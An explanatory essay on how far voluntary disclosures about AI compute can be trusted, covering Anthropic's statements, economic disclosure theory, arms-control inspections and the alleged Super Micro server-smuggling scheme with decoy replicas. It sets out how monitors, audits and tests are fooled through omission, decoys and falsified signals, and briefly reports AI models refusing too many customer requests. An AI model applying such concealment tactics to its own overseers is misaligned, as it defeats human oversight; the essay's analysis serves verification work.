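# How reliable voluntary disclosure is when the discloser may be hiding something

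## What disclosure, monitoring and concealment involve

In voluntary disclosure, a company or a state publishes facts about itself that no law or treaty requires it to publish. In artificial intelligence, these facts mostly concern computing power ("compute"), what AI systems can do, and the precautions around them. Governments, rivals and investors act on such facts, and the party that holds them often gains by distorting them. Outsiders check these disclosures through monitoring, which a dishonest party tries to defeat through concealment.

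On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, and McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. The claim may well be true, but a reader outside the company cannot test it from the statement alone.

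### FLOP, training and inference

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Training builds a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ FLOP with 30 million years of work by a standard laptop, so McCandlish's ceiling is about three million laptop-years.

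The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the run's length in seconds, each chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can reach about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so if the chips achieved a third of that, the run took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders rarely have all four numbers. Knowing how many chips a company has doesn't tell them how many it used for a particular run, or for how long, because the same chips are used for training, experiments and inference (running trained models for customers). Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. From the outside, a data centre used for inference looks much like one used for training.

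### What each side knows

The discloser is the company or state that publishes a claim about itself. It has its chip inventory, the logs of every job that ran on those chips, its unreleased models and its original plans. The observer is anyone outside who tries to check the claim, using the claim itself, the released products and any traces the activity leaves in contracts, shipments and buildings.

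Those traces support only coarse estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, out of a total equal to around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That range spans about a million H100s. An Epoch analyst told Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, so several such runs could fit within the range.

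Some observers get more access. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine test scores of unreleased models and interview its researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. The public therefore has METR's word as well as Anthropic's, which is worth something because METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but most of the evidence is still not public.

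### Accuracy and completeness

A disclosure is accurate if what the discloser declared is true, and complete if the discloser declared everything it should have. Most problems with voluntary disclosure arise because a disclosure can be accurate without being complete.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer trains five models in a year. It releases four, which took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and keeps the fifth, which took 3 × 10²⁶, for its own researchers. The developer can truthfully announce that most of the models it released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. An auditor who re-measured all four released models would find no error, because the announcement doesn't cover the fifth model, which violated the treaty.

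Anthropic is under no such limit, but McCandlish's statement also covers only "released" models. On the same day, the company published Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and 机器之心 noticed three unreleased models on its loss curve, dated August, September and November 2026. Leaving such models out can change the conclusion an observer draws. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included, because progress has sped up.

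*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. The first is to confirm that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules. This means checking that the developer produced its models and outputs in the way it claims and that the test results are genuine. The second is to confirm that no undeclared uses exist, by accounting for all the work done in known data centres and then ruling out hidden ones. The observer has something definite to examine in the first part, but the second requires a search, and the observer may find nothing only because they looked in the wrong place.

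Baker and colleagues list six kinds of monitoring for both halves. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. The technical kinds will probably be possible to circumvent until much more research is done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives a somewhat more hopeful view of the near term, and lists the amount of compute, its location and its split between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. It firmly states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

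Omission takes the least effort of any form of concealment. A discloser who expects an inspection can go further by setting up a decoy or falsifying a signal. A decoy is an object or activity staged so that the observer mistakes it for something else, such as a dummy server in place of a real one. Falsifying a signal means altering a reading, label, document or score to support a false claim.

### What developers publish, and who rewards which figure

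Investors and customers tend to reward a discloser for appearing strong, while regulators, treaty partners and officials who enforce chip export controls tend to reward it for appearing restrained. The discloser can therefore be under pressure both to overstate and to understate the same figure.

| What the discloser publishes | Who rewards a high figure | Who rewards a low figure |
|---|---|---|
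| Chips and data centres | Investors; customers who fear shortages | Treaty partners; export-control officials |
| Compute used in a training run | Investors who read size as strength | Regulators whose rules start at a threshold; investors who prize efficiency |
| Scores on capability tests | Customers, investors, recruits | Regulators and treaty partners, where the ability is dangerous |
| Share of compute spent on safety | Regulators, the public | Investors who see a cost |
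| Length of a pause | Regulators, treaty partners, the public | Investors and customers waiting for the next model |

A discloser who chooses what to count can report very different totals without making a false statement. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists at least $417 billion in commitments made since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says the total could nearly double if cancellable and planned contracts are included. A company seeking investors has reason to quote the larger total, while a state that had promised a rival to limit its chips, or a firm that had bought chips through smugglers, would prefer the narrower definition.

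McCandlish's claim is unusual because Anthropic has an incentive to give a low training figure to both audiences, since it suggests efficiency to investors and restraint to regulators. Some evidence makes it less likely that the claim was a bid to escape regulation, though the figure still cannot be checked. Laboratories normally keep such numbers secret from competitors, and McCandlish accepted that publishing would have some downside for Anthropic. The company had earlier endorsed 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold ten times lower, which it says would cover more Claude models and might burden Anthropic more than most developers. These details come from IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

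Competition also gives companies a reason to disclose nothing. When OpenAI published its loss curve, it acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

The share of resources a company reports using for safety depends partly on which projects it counts as safety work. Anthropic calculated that safety work used 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Even if that figure is accurate, it may not represent the whole year.

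Pauses are the hardest disclosure to check because the discloser is claiming that something did not happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company had seen the November date, as the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) pointed out, and outsiders won't see when the run begins either. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the interval on later training stages, as it would have done anyway. If so, the "pause" would be misleading even if the dates were accurate.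 Another commenter replied that such a public statement would invite a whistleblower if it were a cover. That is a real deterrent, but it depends on someone inside being willing to talk.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it delayed training by more than a month to guard against theft of the model, and that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* weakens that reading somewhat, since it found that nearly a third of the document covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential" ones.

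Investors do not always punish restraint. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay. But according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the essay may explain little of the rise. Pressure from customers is easier to see. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic trying to loosen some safeguards after customers complained that its models refused too many requests.

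### How far a check should move the observer

Any check on a disclosure has a detection rate, which is the share of real violations it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant cases it flags. The probability that a flagged discloser is cheating depends on both rates and on how common cheating is among all the disclosers checked.

If 5% of 2,000 disclosers cheat, there are 100 cheats and 1,900 honest disclosers. A check that detects 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest disclosers will flag 90 cheats and 19 honest disclosers, so a flagged discloser has about an 83% chance of being a cheat. The check clears the other 1,891, of whom 10 are cheats, so a clean result lowers the probability of cheating from 5% to about 0.5%.

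If the false-alarm rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the check still flags 90 cheats but also flags 190 honest parties, so the probability of cheating after an alarm drops to 32%. After a clean result, the probability is about 0.6%, almost the same as at the lower false-alarm rate. More false alarms make an alarm much less informative but barely affect a clean result, whose reliability depends mainly on how many cheats the check misses.

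The likelihood ratio puts this in one number. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the discloser is cheating than if it is honest. For an alarm it equals the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so 90 for the first check and 9 for the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes one multiplication:

odds of cheating after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

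A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 19, which is the same 32%. An observer who started at 30% would reach 79% after the same alarm, so two governments can disagree in good faith about what one reading means. A second alarm from an independent check of the same quality would take the first observer from 32% to 81%. But if one faulty power meter feeds both checks, the second alarm adds nothing.

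A detection rate also applies only to the kind of cheating that the check can detect. If a decoy cut the first check's detection rate from 90% to 30%, a clean result would lower the probability of cheating only from 5% to 3.6%. Omission can make a clean result completely uninformative. A check that examines only declared training runs is no more likely to raise an alarm when the discloser has hidden another run elsewhere. Its likelihood ratio for that violation is 1, so the observer's estimate stays at 5% no matter how many clean results the check returns.

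## When a disclosure or a silence tells the observer something

Observers can learn from a refusal to disclose as well as from a disclosure. If honest companies nearly always publish a figure and dishonest ones withhold it, an observer should become suspicious of a company that stays silent, even without other evidence. Economists have worked out when that inference holds, starting from a result called unraveling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Under their conditions, observers treat silence as such bad news that nearly everyone discloses.

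### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose each of many companies has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it guards its AI models against theft, and every score is equally common. Each company knows its own score and can either prove it for free or stay silent, but it cannot forge a proof. Observers reward a company according to the score they believe it has, and they treat a silent company as having the average score of all the silent ones.

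If no company disclosed, observers would value every company at 50. A company with a score of 80 would gain 30 points by proving it, and every company above 50 would gain something. Once those companies disclose, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Those above 25 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the average to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. The process ends at a score of 0, where disclosing makes no difference to a company's valuation.

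These rounds don't have to actually take place, because a company at 40 can work out in advance that silence will end up worth less than 40. If all the conditions held, a government would learn as much from voluntary disclosure as from a legal duty to disclose.

### Having no evidence, or paying to show it

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that every company has evidence. Some companies have never been audited and cannot prove it, so a company with bad audit results can pretend it was never audited.

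Take 900 companies, of which 100 (one in nine) have no evidence. Call the cutoff T: companies with evidence disclose if they score above T and hide if they score below it. A company exactly at T must be indifferent, so observers must value silence at T. The silent group consists of the 100 companies without evidence, whose average score is 50, and 8T companies hiding a score below T, whose average is T/2. Therefore

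T = (100 × 50 + 8T × T/2) / (100 + 8T)

which gives T = 25. Two hundred companies hide bad scores among the 100 that have nothing to show. A company that scores below 25 is always silent, while one that scores above 25 is silent only if it lacks evidence, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 9. An observer who began with a 25% chance that a company scores below 25 should raise it to 75% on hearing nothing.

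If a share q of companies has no evidence, the cutoff is 100√q / (1 + √q). Because of the square root, even a little doubt about whether a company has evidence lets a surprisingly large number of bad companies hide it. If only 1% lack evidence, the worst 9% of those that have it can still hide it.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, every company can prove its score, but disclosure is costly. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the advantage that competitors gain, as when OpenAI's loss curve showed rivals more clearly where it stood. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 10 points, companies below 20 stay silent. Observers value each silent company at the group's average of 10, which is also what a company at exactly 20 would have left after paying to prove its score.

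*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats the two models as one, since a company without evidence in effect faces an infinite cost of disclosure. Its equation gives the cutoffs below, including the one for when both obstacles are present.

| Obstacle to disclosure | Companies with evidence hide scores below | Observers value silence at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% have no evidence | 9 | 9 |
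| One in nine has no evidence | 25 | 25 |
| Half have no evidence | 41 | 41 |
| Disclosure costs 10 points | 20 | 10 |
| One in nine has no evidence and disclosure costs 10 points | 36 | 26 |

But costs do not always stop unraveling. In the example, the gap between the best silent company and the average silent company shrinks as companies leave the silent group, and disclosure stops when the gap equals the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if very large losses are common enough, the gap never shrinks that far. A moderately bad company then pays to disclose because observers would otherwise group it with companies that have very large losses.

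Unraveling also requires observers to respond to every small improvement in a score, but many observers have only a few possible responses. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) give the example of a buyer who will buy a product bundle only if its expected quality is at least 75 out of 100. If every seller with quality between 50 and 100 proves only that it is at least 50, the average quality in that group is 75, so the buyer buys from all of them, although half of them are below 75. Sellers above 75 have no reason to reveal more, because they make the sale anyway.

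A regulator who either grants or refuses a licence is in the buyer's position. The same game also has an outcome in which everyone reveals everything. The regulator can aim for it by treating every vague claim as the worst figure the claim allows, so that "at least 50" counts as 50. McCandlish's statement that most Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is similarly vague, because it places the models below a regulatory threshold without giving a figure for any of them.

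### Proving that nothing is missing

A company can prove that it has a chip, a training run or a project by showing it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others.

Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, analyses this problem with the example of a new hedge fund. The fund trades privately for a while before it accepts outside investors, then shows them its trading record. Investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can leave out a bad early stretch. However long a record the manager shows, a longer one might exist, so investors always have some doubt. A manager with a long record can imitate one with a short record, but not the reverse.

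Similarly, a developer with a hidden fifth model can imitate one that trained only four. The honest developer has the most to gain from setting itself apart, but the other developer has all the same documents. Unraveling can't start here because it requires the best discloser to first prove that it is the best.

Companies can often prove that they have at least a certain amount of something, but rarely that they have no more. Sceptical investors can push a company to prove how many chips it has, because the company wants to show a high figure. Sceptical treaty partners want proof of a low figure, and they cannot get it just by being sceptical. They need a total from another source, such as a manufacturer's sales records, to compare with the declaration.

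In Jiang's model, unflattering details are little evidence that a discloser is honest, and they do not show that the record is complete. In equilibrium the fund manager often includes some early losses that the manager could have left out. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that some managers would do better by showing a slightly bad one. Investors therefore give no extra credit for the losses.

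A company can also avoid creating the evidence. Dye's companies lack evidence by chance, but an AI developer decides which tests to run on its own models. If it never tested a model for a dangerous ability, it can truthfully report that it has found no sign of one. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender privately chooses which experiments to run and which results to reveal, and can mislead through either choice. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2024) finds that if a discloser can prove at least some news that is better than observers already expect, everything it learns becomes known in equilibrium, but it keeps its influence by choosing what not to learn.

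Escudé's remedy is to let a discloser prove only conclusive good news and to make all other claims worthless, which is the best arrangement for the observer. The discloser then has a reason to investigate fully, because a partial investigation earns it no credit.

### Claims that nobody can prove

In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, disclosers have no way to prove their claims, and they can lie without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. If companies always want observers to believe their scores are higher, every company will make whichever claim most raises observers' estimate of its score, so the claims carry no information.

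Cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides' interests are close. Suppose a company wants observers to believe that its score is 10 points higher than it is, but no more than that. Two messages, "low" and "high", can then be credible. Observers take "low" to mean 0 to 30, with an average of 15, and "high" to mean 30 to 100, with an average of 65. A company at 30 would like observers to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Companies below 30 prefer "low" and companies above 30 prefer "high". Three or more messages wouldn't work, because companies near each boundary would choose the higher message. If companies want to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even two messages don't work.

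With public claims about compute, the discloser's and observer's interests are usually far apart. A treaty partner wants to know the true figure, while a state in breach wants its partner to believe a compliant figure, however large the breach. Unless the state offers proof or faces a penalty for lying, its declaration provides almost no evidence of the true figure.

Most public statements fall between proof and cheap talk, because a liar risks a lawsuit, a leak or a loss of reputation. Navin Kartik's 2009 model covers such statements. Suppose the penalty for each additional point of exaggeration is larger than for the one before, and the penalty for the tenth equals what a company gains when observers' belief rises by one point. Companies in the middle of the scale will then exaggerate by about ten points. Observers who understand this subtract ten and arrive at roughly the right score,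 although nearly every claim they heard was false. They also subtract ten points from an honest company's claim, and so underrate it.

Subtracting the expected exaggeration from a company's claim fails near the top of the scale, where companies with different scores all claim 100 and observers cannot tell them apart. It also requires observers to know the penalty for lying. Heavier penalties reduce exaggeration, so observers who overestimate the penalty will subtract too little.

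### Tests that the discloser can cheat

A measurement should be better evidence than a claim, unless the discloser can interfere with it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines how a regulator should design a test when it knows that the company being tested can secretly alter what the test measures, at a cost that grows with the size of the alteration. Its main example is vehicle emissions tests, where some carmakers installed software, known as defeat devices, that reduced emissions during a test and let them rise again on the road.

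Perez-Richet and Skreta's answer to faked scores is to set the pass mark above the level the regulator cares about. Suppose a company complies if its true score is at least 50, and faking one point costs 5% of what a pass is worth. With a pass mark of 50, companies with true scores from 30 to 49 would fake their way through. With a pass mark of 70, a company at 49 would need to fake 21 points, which costs more than a pass is worth, so it doesn't try. A company at 55 fakes 15 points and passes. Every compliant company passes and every other company fails, even though many of the compliant ones cheated. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to induce it.

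The result gets worse as faking gets cheaper. If faking a point costs 1.25% of the value of a pass, a company whose real score is 40 would gain by faking its way to even a pass mark of 100, since the 60 points would cost it 75% of that value. The best test therefore passes such a company a quarter of the time on its real score, which leaves it nothing to gain by faking. If faking is cheaper still, the regulator also has to fail some compliant companies.

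If a company loses nothing by falsifying a result, the regulator can learn something useful only if it can detect the falsification, whatever pass mark it sets. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that detection helps most when the company loses little by falsifying. Detection lets the regulator discount a result in proportion to how much the company has altered it, so the company no longer gains by altering it.

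All of this assumes the regulator knows how easily each company can cheat. In related work, companies differ in this ability and keep it private, so a high score partly reflects skill at gaming the test.

### How people read silence in practice

Unraveling also depends on observers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs, so they could distinguish a sender's mistake from a sensible reaction to a gullible receiver.

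Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions.

A minority of credulous observers can let many companies hide low scores. In the earlier example, companies have scores from 0 to 100, and all of them can prove their scores for free. If a third of observers value every silent company at 50, and the rest correctly use the average score of the silent companies, those below 25 will stay silent. The cutoff is also 25 in Dye's model when one company in nine lacks evidence.

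The finding about feedback matters for AI because a government may never learn why a rival won't describe a training run, whereas investors see a company's results every quarter and can use them to learn what its silences meant.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to the earnings forecasts that company managers publish and found many forecasts of bad news. This should not happen in models with a single fixed cost of disclosure, where every company whose news falls below a cutoff stays silent. The researchers conclude that disclosure costs are high on average and differ widely between companies in ways outsiders cannot see. Silence may therefore mean quite different things at different companies.

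### Honest parties that refuse inspection

Some parties comply fully but refuse to prove it because the proof would make them vulnerable to a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented most arms control. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep to the agreement.

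Their model makes the first requirement precise. A state that arms in secret succeeds in any given period with probability λ, and if it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability d. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, S, if it succeeds openly or is caught. It pays a cost k to try and gains G if it succeeds. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the state complies if

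(λ + d(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

With λ = 0.1, G = 50, k = 1 and S = 8, the right side is 4, and a detection rate of about 44% is enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. But if inspections that catch 44% of attempts also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no agreement is possible, even if neither side wants to arm.

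Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. US intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but they attributed this to Iraq's skill at concealment and concluded in 2002 that the programmes continued. The United States invaded the following year.

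The agencies had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed it, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But the agencies erred by giving too little weight to the possibility that a state with nothing left to hide would still refuse.

The strength of a refusal as evidence of cheating depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which cheats refuse inspection divided by the rate at which honest states do. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of cheating and every cheat refuses. If only 3% of honest states refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to about 64%. If half of honest states refuse because inspections would endanger them, a refusal raises it only to about 10%.

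Agreements have been easiest to reach when compliance could be checked without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Checking compliance is hardest when the restricted activity looks like an innocent one and takes place alongside other secrets. Both are true of large data centres, where training a model resembles ordinary customer work from the outside, and the same buildings contain the model's parameters and customers' data.

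*From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a paper on the economic theory of disclosure, studies a sender whose audience will use whatever it learns to drive a harder bargain. Merely being able to disclose can leave the sender worse off than having no evidence, because the audience may hold silence against the sender.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, reply that an honest party could disclose if it could first bind the other side not to exploit what it learns. They illustrate this with two countries disputing territory. Country 2 may be weak or strong, and it has a vulnerability in one of two places. Inspectors who measured its strength would also find the vulnerability, which country 1 could then attack.

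Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and each side loses 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. If country 1 thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country would accept. A strong country 2 refuses, fights, and expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If country 2 proved its strength, country 1 would offer 0.6 but also attack the weak point, leaving country 2 worse off than war would. The earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), works through this reasoning and then changes the rules so that country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has committed to offer 0.7 and leave the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from war.

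DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such conditional commitments can support any efficient outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. The commitments take effect only if everyone makes them, and a party that refuses learns nothing and is punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe computer programs that could carry out these commitments by reading and simulating one another. Each program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which prevents an endless loop of simulations but lets a cheat gain slightly.

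In practice, each side would have to prove that the program it shows actually controls its behaviour, and the other side might read secrets directly from the code. The authors suggest letting copies of AI agents inspect one another inside a sealed system that erases itself if a copy tries to leak anything. They acknowledged in 2023 that no human institution or AI system had the degree of transparency and commitment their result requires.

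A more modest solution is to let the discloser prove the disputed fact without revealing the secrets around it. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would do so voluntarily, and country 1 could safely treat silence as a sign of weakness. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a check that confirms how much compute a training run used without exposing the model's parameters. Honest developers would then have much less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of dishonesty. The check would still cover only the runs that developers declared.

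## How decoys defeat an inspection, and what exposes them

An inspector who gets into a building still has to judge whether the objects inside are what the discloser claims. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had tried to exploit this difficulty by filling rented warehouses with thousands of imitation AI servers.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. US rules forbid sending the most advanced ones to China without a licence. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to evade the rules. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial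 Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, referred to as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their final user, and sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Company-1 was the discloser here, since it told Super Micro where the servers would stay. The first observer was Super Micro's compliance team. It put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that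 Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China.

The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection, and prosecutors allege that the group brought out some of the same replicas. On 18 December 2025 a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. According to the indictment, Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. If the allegations are true, the two inspections were not independent checks, because inspectors were shown some of the same replicas both times.

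Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as 彭 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *美超微捲25億美元AI晶片走私案！關聯承包商認罪*. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, a month after other outlets had covered the plea. Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March announcement had listed only the first three counts. The reports of the plea still rely on the indictment for details of the replicas and stickers, and quote nothing Sun said about them in court.

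Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), so the allegations about lifted holds and steered audits remain unproven. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November 2026, but by December EconoTimes reported a court date of 3 May 2027. The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

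Investigators are still collecting evidence. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reported in December that prosecutors had demanded information from Nvidia, as a witness, about the diverted servers. Singapore's government is also investigating possible false declarations. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, the government complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

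The Justice Department credits the FBI with uncovering the scheme but does not explain what first made investigators suspicious. The surveillance footage shows how the December staging worked, if prosecutors have read it correctly. The footage may have been the original lead, or agents may have obtained it after they suspected Company-1. It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department's inspectors believed what they saw in December.

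A special committee of Super Micro's board had already examined the company in 2024, after its auditor, EY, resigned, and had also found no evidence that employees knowingly evaded export rules. But the committee looked mostly at shipments that might have gone to Russia, as The National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) points out, so its finding was weak evidence about China. Super Micro also had a financial reason not to look too hard at Company-1, the alleged front company. The Wire China calculated that Company-1 accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

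### Why a better test matters more than a bigger sample

Suppose a share d of the servers in a warehouse are fakes. An inspector picks n of them at random and applies a test that exposes a fake with probability q. Each test then finds a fake with probability dq, and

chance of catching at least one fake ≈ 1 − (1 − dq)ⁿ

If 5% of the servers are fakes and the test never misses one, testing 60 servers at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of catching at least one fake. The size of the warehouse hardly matters. The chance is 95.5% with 2,107 servers and 95.4% with a million.

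A count by eye cannot expose a replica that looks right, so q is 0 and the formula gives 0 for any n. An inspector who counts all 2,107 servers learns no more about fakes than one who counts 60. The table shows results between these extremes when 5% of the servers are fake.

| Chance that one test exposes a fake (q) | 60 servers tested | 600 servers tested | All 2,107 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | over 99.9% | 100% |
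| 50% | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 26% | 65% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within limits, an inspector can make up for a weak test by sampling more servers. A test that is a tenth as good needs a sample ten times as large. But the test matters more than the sample size, because the discloser can attack it directly. A discloser who designs a replica that passes the test can use that design for every replica in the warehouse. This reduces q to 0 for all of them, and no sample size can make up for that.

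If the prosecutors' account is right, nearly everything the auditors counted in August 2025 was fake. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed replicas that did not work. Checking serial numbers would have been little better than counting, because someone could move the stickers from one machine to another.

Disclosers will adapt to whatever test they expect, so the best test is one that a fake can pass only by having the property the inspector cares about. A replica that starts up needs working electronics, so it costs more than an empty case. A replica that can match the declared chips' speed on a demanding calculation needs chips about as good, so faking saves the discloser very little.

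The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the sample. If Company-1 had learned in advance which 60 servers the auditors would test, it could have kept 60 real ones and sent the rest to China. The formula also assumes that each test succeeds or fails independently, which is untrue if the auditor is working for the discloser. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the auditor is corrupt and will report nothing. The chance of catching a fake with 60 perfect tests then falls from 95% to 67%, and testing every server would raise it only to 70%. After those 60 tests, adding a second auditor whom the discloser did not choose helps more than any number of extra tests by the first.

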